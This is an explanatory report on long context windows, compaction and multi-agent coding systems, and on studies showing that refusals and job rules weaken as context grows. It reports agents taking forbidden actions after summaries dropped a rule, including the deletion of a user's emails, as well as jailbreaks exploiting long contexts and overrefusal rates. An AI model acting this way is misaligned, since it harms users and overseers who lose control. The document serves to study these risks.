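# Long context windows and multi-agent coordination in language models: what they change for safety

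## Context windows, agents and teams of agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in small pieces called tokens. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People first used them mostly for short exchanges, but by the end of 2026 they were also carrying out jobs that ran for hours, such as rewriting a large piece of software. This became practical because context windows, which set how much text a model can take into account at once, grew to about a million tokens, and because developers built ways for several copies of a model to split a job and exchange work. Both developments matter for AI safety, because a long job done by many copies leaves more room for errors, misuse and unwanted behaviour, and gives a human supervisor far more to read.

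### Tokens, attention and the context window

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several, so a token averages roughly three quarters of an English word. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Anthropic's developer page *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 555,000 for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a newer tokenizer. Two context windows of the same size in tokens can therefore differ by about a quarter in how much English they hold.

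The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, the model's earlier answers, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the new answer. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The model stores nothing between calls, so the surrounding software supplies the conversation again each time, and whatever it leaves out has no influence on the answer.

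Attention connects the tokens in a context window, so a model can link a pronoun on the last page of a contract to a name on the first. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query and the key of each token up to that point, which gives a score for how much each of those tokens matters to the current one. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In symbols, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ*/√*d*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to *i*, where *d* is the length of the query and key lists.

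### Why length is expensive

Attention in its plain form compares every token with itself and every token before it, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n*+1)/2 comparisons. A thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons, and a million tokens need about 500 billion. This growth is quadratic, so a text twice as long needs about four times the comparisons. *Context on Context*, Manheim's short history of the term, overstates the growth in computation for early models of this design by calling it exponential. Quadratic growth still kept windows small for years, until several generations of better methods for encoding each token's position, among other advances, made longer ones workable.

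Memory is the other cost. A model that writes a long answer would waste enormous effort if it recomputed the keys and values of the whole text for each new token, so the software stores them. The size of that store, per token, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A layer is one round of attention and further processing, the heads are attention units that work side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. An open model with about 70 billion parameters typically has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token then takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, so a million tokens take about 328 GB. A single conversation of that length needs more than four times the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used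 AI chip, before counting the model's own parameters. The hardware also has to reread all this stored data for every new token.

Designers can halve the memory needed by storing each number in one byte. Using 8 key-value heads already reduces it, since a model with 64 would need 2.6 terabytes. Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not publish these dimensions, so the example gives only the scale of the problem.

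Prices follow the cost only loosely. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra and raises the output price by half for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. When Anthropic opened the full window on two of its models in 2026, however, it charged the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

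The discount on repeated text matters more for long jobs. When a request begins with text the provider has already processed, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values, and OpenAI then charges $1 per million tokens for that text instead of $10. A program that calls the model a hundred times, with an average of 100,000 tokens in the window, sends ten million tokens in total. That costs $100 at the full rate, but not much more than $10 if nearly all of the text is reused.

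### One agent on a long job

An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing. It distinguishes the model from the harness, the software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results as new text, and from the scaffold, which supplies tools, files and memory. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot with good instructions, because it lets the system try something, see it fail and try something else.

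Suppose a company has three million tokens of code and asks a coding agent to replace an outdated payment library throughout it. The context window starts with, say, 15,000 tokens: the harness's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a file of project rules and the user's request, which includes an order to leave the live customer database alone. The model writes a short plan and a tool call that searches for every file that mentions the library. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the window. The model then opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The full record of all this is the agent's transcript.

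Each round adds text to the context window and removes none. At 5,000 tokens a round, the window contains 150,000 tokens after 27 rounds and a million after 197. The agent runs out of space long before it has read the three million tokens of code.

The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a procedure in which the model summarises the conversation so far when the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. The system puts the summary in a special block, drops every message before it and carries on. The default threshold is only 15 per cent of a million-token window, but Anthropic also gives a reason to compact besides saving space, which is that models struggle to stay focused as a conversation grows.

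The summary determines what the agent can still use after that point. By default, Anthropic asks the model to write down anything helpful to the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The request does not mention prohibitions, so the order about the customer database survives only if the model includes it anyway. Researchers have since measured this weakness. A developer can replace the summary instructions, or have the system pause after the summary and put chosen messages back in.

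OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar feature, except that it condenses the earlier conversation into an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Reviewers therefore cannot read the summary from which the agent continued, as they can with Claude. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains how testers can still reproduce the conditions by switching on the providers' own compaction in Inspect, the software that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to evaluate models.

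A careful agent also keeps notes in files. In the payment job, it might list the modules it has finished, the command that runs the tests and a quirk in the billing code. These notes outlast compaction because they are stored on disk, and the agent can load them back into its window when needed. Manheim concludes that an agent's environment is now "a latent future context window". Anything the agent can read may later influence it, including text written by others. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in project files, and OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit every such file the model can access.

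### Dividing the job

Compaction lets one agent work through the three million tokens in sequence. With the default threshold and 15,000 tokens of standing instructions, it would need more than twenty summaries to reach the end, and a detail from the first batch of files would have to be carried through every one. Alternatively, one instance, the orchestrator, can divide the task and assign the parts to other instances, called subagents, each with its own window. Ten subagents could each take 300,000 tokens of code and return a 2,000-token report, which would add 20,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context. Anthropic says a main purpose of subagents in Claude Code, its coding tool, is to keep the exploration out of the main conversation and return only the result.

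Splitting a text into *k* equal parts, each read by a separate instance, also reduces the work of attention by cutting the number of comparisons between tokens to about 1/*k*. Three million tokens in ten parts need about 450 billion comparisons, while a single window, if one that large existed, would need 4.5 trillion. The instances can also work at the same time. But splitting the text adds overhead, because each instance has to load the project's instructions separately and exchange messages with the others.

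Dividing a job among agents still requires summaries. The orchestrator's brief to a subagent summarizes what the orchestrator has in its window, and the subagent's report summarizes what it found. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a new team member receives the project's standing files and a written brief but none of the lead's conversation. The order about the customer database reaches that member only if the lead passes it on or a project file already contains it. A job too big for one window therefore relies on summaries, whether between earlier and later stages of one run (compaction) or between instances (delegation). Long jobs commonly use both, which is why long contexts and multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages or share files while they work, have arrived together.

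One of the two main forms of multi-agent system is a tree, which OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes. A root agent creates subagents, which can create their own subagents, and all of them share the root's model and tools. By default, three subagents can be active at once. Developers can raise that number with no fixed maximum, and OpenAI does not limit the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents in a run. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the previous one or when several agents would compete for the same resource.

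Anthropic's agent teams are flatter. A lead agent creates teammates, which pick tasks from a shared list and write to one another directly through mailboxes. Teammates cannot create more teammates, but they can start their own subagents. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work and notes that token use rises in proportion to their number.

In these teams, the software labels each message between agents as coming from another Claude session, so that the recipient does not mistake it for the user's word. A teammate cannot approve a permission request on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to act. But when a teammate in planning mode submits its plan, the software approves it immediately without review by the lead, although later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks. Once a user has switched the feature on, a team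 can also form without anyone requesting it, because the software turns any subagent that Claude gives a name into a teammate.

### The tools at the end of 2026

Context windows of about a million tokens are now common among leading models, including some of the cheapest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' own pages, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that the model writes up to 64,000 tokens in a standard response and up to a million when it works in the background. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) gives the price of Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, as $0.10 per million input tokens, so filling its window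 costs ten cents, compared with $8 for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Provision for work with several agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | Tree of subagents, in beta; three active by default | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Subagents in Claude Code; agent teams as an experiment, off by default | TecAdmin, Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000, input and output combined | Coordinates subagents that run on the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in Google's Antigravity tool | NDTV Profit |
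| Muse Ember | 1,000,000 | Cheap enough for the repeated subtasks of larger agent systems | ETV Bharat |

Developers no longer have to build their own software for running agents. OpenAI's *Agents API* offers the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, as a hosted service. It runs commands in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. It also summarises earlier work as the context window fills, delegates parts of a job to subagents and resumes a session where it left off. The service is in public beta, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* shows that a developer can turn on subagents with a few lines of settings. Anthropic has a comparable service. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that in August 2026 the service gained an optional spending cap, which pauses a session when the limit is reached. That month it also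 gained an advisor, a model at least as capable as the main agent's own, which the main agent can consult during a job. Agents on this service can also attach memory stores, which hold their notes.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among parallel subagents. OpenAI finds that the model may delegate less often than developers want, and provides a prompt to encourage every agent, including subagents, to delegate whenever that could save time or improve quality.

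People who worry about severe harm from AI, such as large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, pay attention to these features because they reduce human supervision. A person who reads a chatbot's answer can decide whether to act on it, but an agent on a long job takes hundreds of actions between human checks. A team of five agents working 200 rounds each goes through a thousand rounds. Reid and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents add further risks. Their own concerns include oversight that saturates before people can step in, messages between agents that drift beyond what a human can read, and groups with abilities that no single member has. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on such failures,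 and some of these concerns are still conjecture. The loss of supervision is easier to establish because it can result from an ordinary setting. Anthropic states that if a user starts the lead agent of a Claude Code team with permission checks switched off, every teammate also starts without them.

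## How ability and refusals change as the context fills

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use all of them well. Its usable window is the length up to which it still does a particular job about as well as it would with a short text. This length varies with the job, and developers do not advertise it. An agent deep into a long run may miss facts or instructions that are still in its window, and it may respond differently to a harmful request than it would have at the start.

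### Finding one sentence and combining many

The best-known test of a long context window is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which testers hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to report it. Attention suits this task because the question usually resembles the hidden sentence and little else in the text. That sentence therefore gets a much higher attention score than the text around it, and the model can find it in one lookup. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. *SCOUT* (2026), which proposes a method for reading long texts, warns that such test results create the illusion that the problem of long contexts is solved.

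Most real work requires a model to combine facts. A lawyer might upload 20 supplier contracts and ask which expire before March. The model has to find 20 dates, some of which are stated only indirectly ("three years after delivery"), and missing one can make the answer wrong. If the model finds each fact with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, it finds all *k* facts with probability *pᵏ*. A model that finds each date 95 per cent of the time therefore has only a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20, while one that finds each date 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance, even though the two would score almost the same on a test that asks for a single fact.

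Other questions form a chain, where the model needs each fact to work out what to look for next. *SCOUT* cites older benchmarks in which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was implicit, and in which models failed to combine evidence from different parts of a document.

How well a model uses a fact also depends on where the fact appears in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, which first appeared in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models answered best when it was near the beginning or end and worse when it was in the middle. Those models had much smaller windows than today's, and how position affects newer models is still an open question. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) places school maths problems in filler text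 for nine models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and calls position a blind spot in reasoning benchmarks.

### Scores at up to a million tokens

MRCR v2 is a harder retrieval test than one with a single needle. In its eight-needle version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests with different answers, and the model has to reproduce a particular answer, such as the third of eight poems on the same subject. This requires it to tell similar exchanges apart and keep track of their order.

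R&D World, citing Google's evaluation card, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 per cent at 128,000 tokens and 26.3 per cent at a million. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 per cent at a million tokens and Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores. AllThings.How, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below Opus 4.6 on this test, although Opus 4.7 was better at coding.

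| Model | Score at a shorter length | Score at or near a million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% at 1M | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128K | 26.3% at 1M | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% at 1M | AllThings.How |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% at 512K–1M | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% at 1M | AllThings.How |
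| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256K–512K | 73.8% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256K–512K | 96.3% at 512K–1M | OpenAI |

Published figures for the same model differ by about two points, so small gaps in the table mean little. Most of the scores come from the developers, and OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort. Even so, the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra within a year is too large for these factors to explain. At least one model can now retrieve information from nearly all of its advertised window.

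The evidence is less encouraging for tasks that require combining facts, though most of it comes from older models. *CorpusQA* (2026) has questions that depend on a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 at 128,000 tokens and 50.73 at a million, which was still by far the best result at that length. MiniMax-M1-80k scored 11.63. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models and found that scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. They fell most on questions that required combining information across documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 did worse than the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B did at 32,000, and it made up answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that did not exist.

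The difficulty of a long-context task depends on more than its length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and makes the questions harder in several ways. It tests models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models do quite well on the easier versions, but every model's performance falls sharply as the difficulty rises. A developer who asks whether a model "works at 128K" therefore needs to specify the task.

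Agents face a further problem because they choose what to read. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), testers can enlarge the environment that comes with each task. At 8,000 tokens, most models solved more than 70 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96 per cent, but accuracy dropped quickly as the environment grew. The gap between the leading closed models and the open ones widened from about 32,000 tokens, and in the longer settings the closed models were two to three times as accurate. Models that retrieved more text through their tools tended to do better, so some of the weaker agents may have failed because they stopped searching too early.

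The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports only ProgramBench and gives no retrieval scores. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, without seeing the source code. The agent works in five episodes, each with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens, and continues from the code left by the previous episode. Opus 5 passed 83 per cent of the hidden tests after one episode and 93 per cent after five. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, went from 80 to 90 per cent. This task is much closer to how people use agents than retrieval tests are. But the agent had both an empty window and more working time in each later episode, so the scores cannot show whether it got worse as any one window filled.

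### Refusals in a padded context

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the usual safety tests check this with short prompts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how an agent's refusals and ability change when its context already contains a lot of other text. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark whose public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. It also has harmless tasks for comparison. Each task takes several tool calls, and the tools only imitate real ones such as a search engine or a social media account. A rubric scores how much of the task the agent completes, from 0 to 1. Another language model reads the exchange and decides whether the agent refused.

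The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that poor planning would not hide the effect of length. They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of text that the agent did not need (up to 800,000 for one model). They compared four kinds of padding, placed before or after the task: random tokens, fiction, reference material on the task's subject, and descriptions of unrelated tasks. The results for random tokens after the task were as follows.

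| Model | Advertised window | Ability on harmless tasks | Refusal rate on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | 80% without padding, 40% at 200K | About 5% without padding, about 40% at 200K |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | Steep fall between 50K and 100K, zero at 200K | About 80% without padding, far lower at 200K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Down by 10 points at the longest padding | Slightly lower up to 50K, higher near the limit |
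| GPT-5 | 400K | Stable up to 10K, the longest test | Very high throughout, up to 150K |

Hadeliya and colleagues report in their summary that models with windows of one to two million tokens lose more than 50 per cent of their ability at 100,000 tokens. Their detailed results support this most clearly for Grok 4 Fast, while GPT-4.1-nano did not lose half its score on harmless tasks until 200,000 tokens. They also report Grok's fall in refusals inconsistently, as a drop from about 80 to about 10 per cent in the abstract, but as a halving at 200,000 tokens in the results section, which would leave it at about 40 per cent. On either figure, Grok refused less as the context filled and GPT-4.1-nano refused more.

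Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate did not mean that it did more harm, because its score on the harmful tasks collapsed as the context grew to 200,000 tokens. At that length it could not complete the harmless tasks either. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals also does not show that it became more careful. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals, and a model may well decline a task that it can no longer follow. However, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, even though its ability had fallen further.

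With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, while its ability held up. The effect was small, but this is arguably the more worrying case, because a long context becomes dangerous when the model can still do the work and is less likely to refuse it.

GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction, followed by reference material, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order. In both models, ability declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Users are therefore likely to get better work if they paste a long document before their request rather than after it.

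The experiment has several limitations. It tested only four models, none from Anthropic. GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three of the four, including itself, after the researchers checked that it nearly always agreed with the larger GPT-4o. For GPT-5 they used GPT-4o instead, because the smaller judge missed cases in which GPT-5 deflected a request by offering a harmless alternative. They accessed the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters. Real agents also fill their context windows with code, logs and search results, none of which the study tested.

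### Why a late refusal is worse for an agent

An agent that refuses partway through a harmful task may already have acted, whereas a chatbot that stops partway through a harmful answer has only produced text. If an agent spends ten steps collecting people's private details and then refuses to publish them, the details are already in a file that whoever set the task may be able to open. A late refusal can also do damage in legitimate work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database leaves some records in the old system and some in the new one.

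Hadeliya and colleagues separated agents that refused immediately from agents that refused after making at least one tool call. Only a small share of refusals came late, but long contexts raised that share, especially in Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that agents may carry out an innocent-looking search and refuse only at the openly harmful step, such as posting the result. A refusal rate counts early and late refusals equally, but AgentHarm's rubric gives partial credit for the steps an agent completed before it refused, so a run can count as a refusal and still have a harm score above zero.

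### Harmful requests about long documents

Long contexts can weaken safety even when the model has no tools. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,543 test cases, each combining a long text from the web with a request that could lead to an unsafe answer about it. The texts average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. The cases cover seven kinds of safety problem, including illegal activities, privacy and biased opinions, and six kinds of task, including summarising and rewriting. Paid annotators wrote three requests for each text, and the researchers kept the one most likely to lead to an unsafe answer.

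The researchers ran 16 models on each case with the request before the text and again with it after, then ran the request alone. Three instances of GPT-4o mini judged the responses together: one analysed the risks in the request, one summarised the text and one gave the verdict. They judged 92 per cent of a test set of 500 responses correctly.

Every model was less safe with the long text. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, answering safely in 77.7 per cent of cases with the long text, compared with 89.9 per cent for the request alone. GPT-4o fell from 73.7 to 40.4 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2 to 13.4. No model except the two Claude models reached 55 per cent with the long text. Llama-3.1-8B was about as safe as GPT-4o on the request alone but much less safe with the long text, so safety on short requests did not predict safety on long ones.

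The scoring exaggerates the gap, however. A long case counted as safe only if the model answered safely in both orders, while a short case needed only one safe answer. This stricter rule can lower a score only so far. If a model were safe in a share *s* of cases in each order, at least 2*s* − 1 of all cases would be safe in both, even if the failures never overlapped. For GPT-4o, with *s* at 73.7 per cent, that minimum is 47.4 per cent, but the actual result was 40.4, so the long text did make it less safe. The same holds for ten of the sixteen models, though for three of these the margin is only about two points, which errors by the judge could erase. For the other six, the stricter scoring alone could account for the whole drop.

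Lu and colleagues also tested whether the length or the subject of the text was responsible. On 400 of the cases, they gave four models the request alone, with random words, with an unrelated text, or with the original text. All four were least safe with the original text, while random words and unrelated texts had similar effects. On another 200 cases, they varied the length of the text, keeping the most relevant paragraphs each time. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe within the first 500 words of relevant text, then hardly changed up to 8,000.

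An extra prompt reminding the model to be safe improved all four models that received it, but a considerable gap remained between short and long cases.

Examples in the context can matter even more than its subject. In 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, showed that harmful compliance rose with the number of examples in the context, following a power law, which made larger windows a safety problem in themselves. Developers have since put more of their defences outside the model. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and rapid responses to new jailbreaks among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI has given more context to the systems that monitor GPT-6 Astra for cyber misuse.

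### Evidence from newer models

The models in both studies are now old. OpenAI has gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6, DeepSeek from V3.1 to V4, and the Claude 3.5 models that led in *LongSafety* are several generations behind. The exact percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current systems. Researchers have since studied the same question with other designs.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests refusals in long agent runs. The unsafe completion rate was 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7 per cent for the older Llama-3.3-70B. Claude completed only 72 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 97 per cent for Llama, and refused too much in 17 per cent of cases. Some runs began safely and turned unsafe later, which was rare in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. Even models with a low overall rate occasionally failed in some set-ups when long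 runs were repeated, so a single safe run is weak evidence. Unlike the padding experiment, *BLINDSPOT* does not isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that the best models of 2026 refuse more consistently over a long run.

Smaller open models still look fragile. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user to press models over many turns, in some cases about a hundred. For one opening prompt, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave safe answers 46 per cent of the time at the deepest point of the shorter conversations and 28 per cent in the longer ones. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B fell to 15 per cent, the lowest rate in the study. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), small models with extra safety training refused explicit harmful requests in long texts but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful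 aim.

### Why length might change refusals

One explanation is that attention becomes diluted. Because attention weights add up to one, more text means more competition. Suppose one relevant token scores higher than every other token by a margin Δ, and the rest all score the same. With *n* tokens in the context, its weight is

*e*^Δ / (*e*^Δ + *n* − 1).

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than each other token's, it gets about 96 per cent of the attention weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, 18 per cent at 100,000 and 2 per cent at a million. This margin has to grow by about 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer to keep the token's weight constant. If the token is part of a harmful request, a lower weight gives the model a weaker signal to trigger the refusals it learned in training.

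Real models have many attention heads and layers and can learn larger margins, and GPT-6 Astra's retrieval scores suggest that training can overcome much of the dilution. Dilution is a plausible reason for a gradual loss of ability, but it does not explain the refusals well. It would not make GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often, and it cannot easily explain why GPT-4o's refusal rate drops within 500 words and then stays flat.

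The padding's position has better experimental support as an explanation, because Hadeliya and colleagues varied it while keeping the length the same. When the padding came after the task, the agent had to act on a request up to 200,000 tokens back, a distance they think is rare in training. This explains part of the lost ability. But they compared positions by how much of a harmful task the agents completed, and a lower score may result from either incompetence or refusal.

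A third possibility is that developers do most of their safety training on short texts. A model would then have little practice at refusing a request surrounded by a hundred thousand other tokens, and its behaviour there would depend on how its earlier training happens to carry over. This could explain the opposite changes in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, which come from different developers, and the poor match between short and long results in *LongSafety*. But it could also explain almost any other result. Closed developers do not publish the lengths of their safety training examples, so outsiders cannot check whether models trained on more long examples behave more safely in long contexts.

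The content of the context may matter more than its length. In the adversarial conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, while the model's answers kept getting worse. If the model had judged each message on its own, its answers should have improved. Earlier requests and the model's concessions were still in the window, though the study does not present them as the sole cause. The sharp effect of relevant text in *LongSafety* also suggests that content matters more than length.

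Tools can weaken an agent's refusals even before its context gets long. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, both with and without tools. With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose on all three benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, which rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent. Comparing a chatbot given a short prompt with an agent in the middle of a long job would therefore mix the effects of tools and context length. Hadeliya and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents the same tools at every context length.

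Researchers need access to a model's internals to separate these causes, and commercial services do not provide it. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses a method that builds on an earlier finding that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then project a new request's activation onto it to get a refusal score, and add one component of the agent's context at a time to see which lowers the score. The same measurement could be made on an open model, keeping the request and tools fixed while the surrounding text grows from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens. This would show whether the internal refusal signal fades with length or stays strong while the model complies anyway.

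## Instructions that fade or are lost in summaries

A model refuses obviously harmful requests because of its training, whose effect a long context can weaken but not erase. But most rules for a particular job, such as staying out of one customer's database or showing a manager every email before sending it, exist only as text in the context window. Such a rule can lose influence as other text is added, or compaction can leave it out of the summary.

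### Prohibitions and requirements

Omission constraints prohibit an action, such as "Never touch the production database," and commission constraints require one, such as "End each reply with a summary." *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following both kinds equally well. Twelve models from eight providers worked through a scripted debugging session. In the second turn, each model read a policy file with three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked it against all eight rules. The study ran 4,416 trials.

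Mistral Large 3 gave the clearest result. It avoided bullet points in 73 per cent of reports at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. An auditor who checked only for the incident number would have thought the model was still following the policy. Gamage considers this dangerous because the rules that protect passwords and customer data are mostly prohibitions, like the one against bullet points.

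The evidence for a general pattern is weaker than the title suggests. Results for each rule are available for only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule at any depth. Qwen 3.5 used bullet points more often at greater depths, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. Even in Mistral Large 3, the decline came mostly from breaking the bans on bullet points and code blocks, and the model almost never used the first person or the word "however". Models habitually use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, so the result may apply to rules against strong habits more than to prohibitions in general. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that a rule such as "never reveal a password" may fade at a different rate.

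Gamage blames diluted attention, which would hurt prohibitions more because they have to override a habit each time the model writes. The model's own output also reinforces a requirement, because every response with the incident number is another example to continue. Responses that follow a ban on bullet points leave no visible reminder of the ban, and any response that breaks it adds an example of breaking it. The experiment cannot separate these effects from dilution.

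Gamage found that adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools made two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, break rules more often. Slightly longer neutral descriptions, used as a control, produced only 38 per cent of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama. The content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length, as it did in *LongSafety*. The trials never went much beyond 35,000 tokens, so a rule can lose influence long before the context window is full.

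### Rules that a summary leaves out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox. She added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Goldman (2026), writing for Fortune, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Both rely on Yue's account. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent also carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop.

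*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told the agent to continue but approved no deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) examined this process. A session begins with a rule, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company. When ordinary work fills the context, the software passes the older turns, including the rule, to a model that must summarise them within a tight word limit. The summariser tends to keep what the next step needs, such as which files the agent has read and which contract is waiting. It often omits the rule, which is old and has no bearing on the current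 subtask. The user then asks the agent to send the contract to an outside lawyer, and the agent decides from the summary and the request.

Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, with 27 sessions per model in each condition. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent took the forbidden action.

| Model | Never received the rule | Rule in full view | After one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
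| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen concludes from the DeepSeek figures that summarising a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with 27 sessions per condition, there were 16 violations when the rule was summarised and 10 when it was never stated, a difference that could easily be chance.

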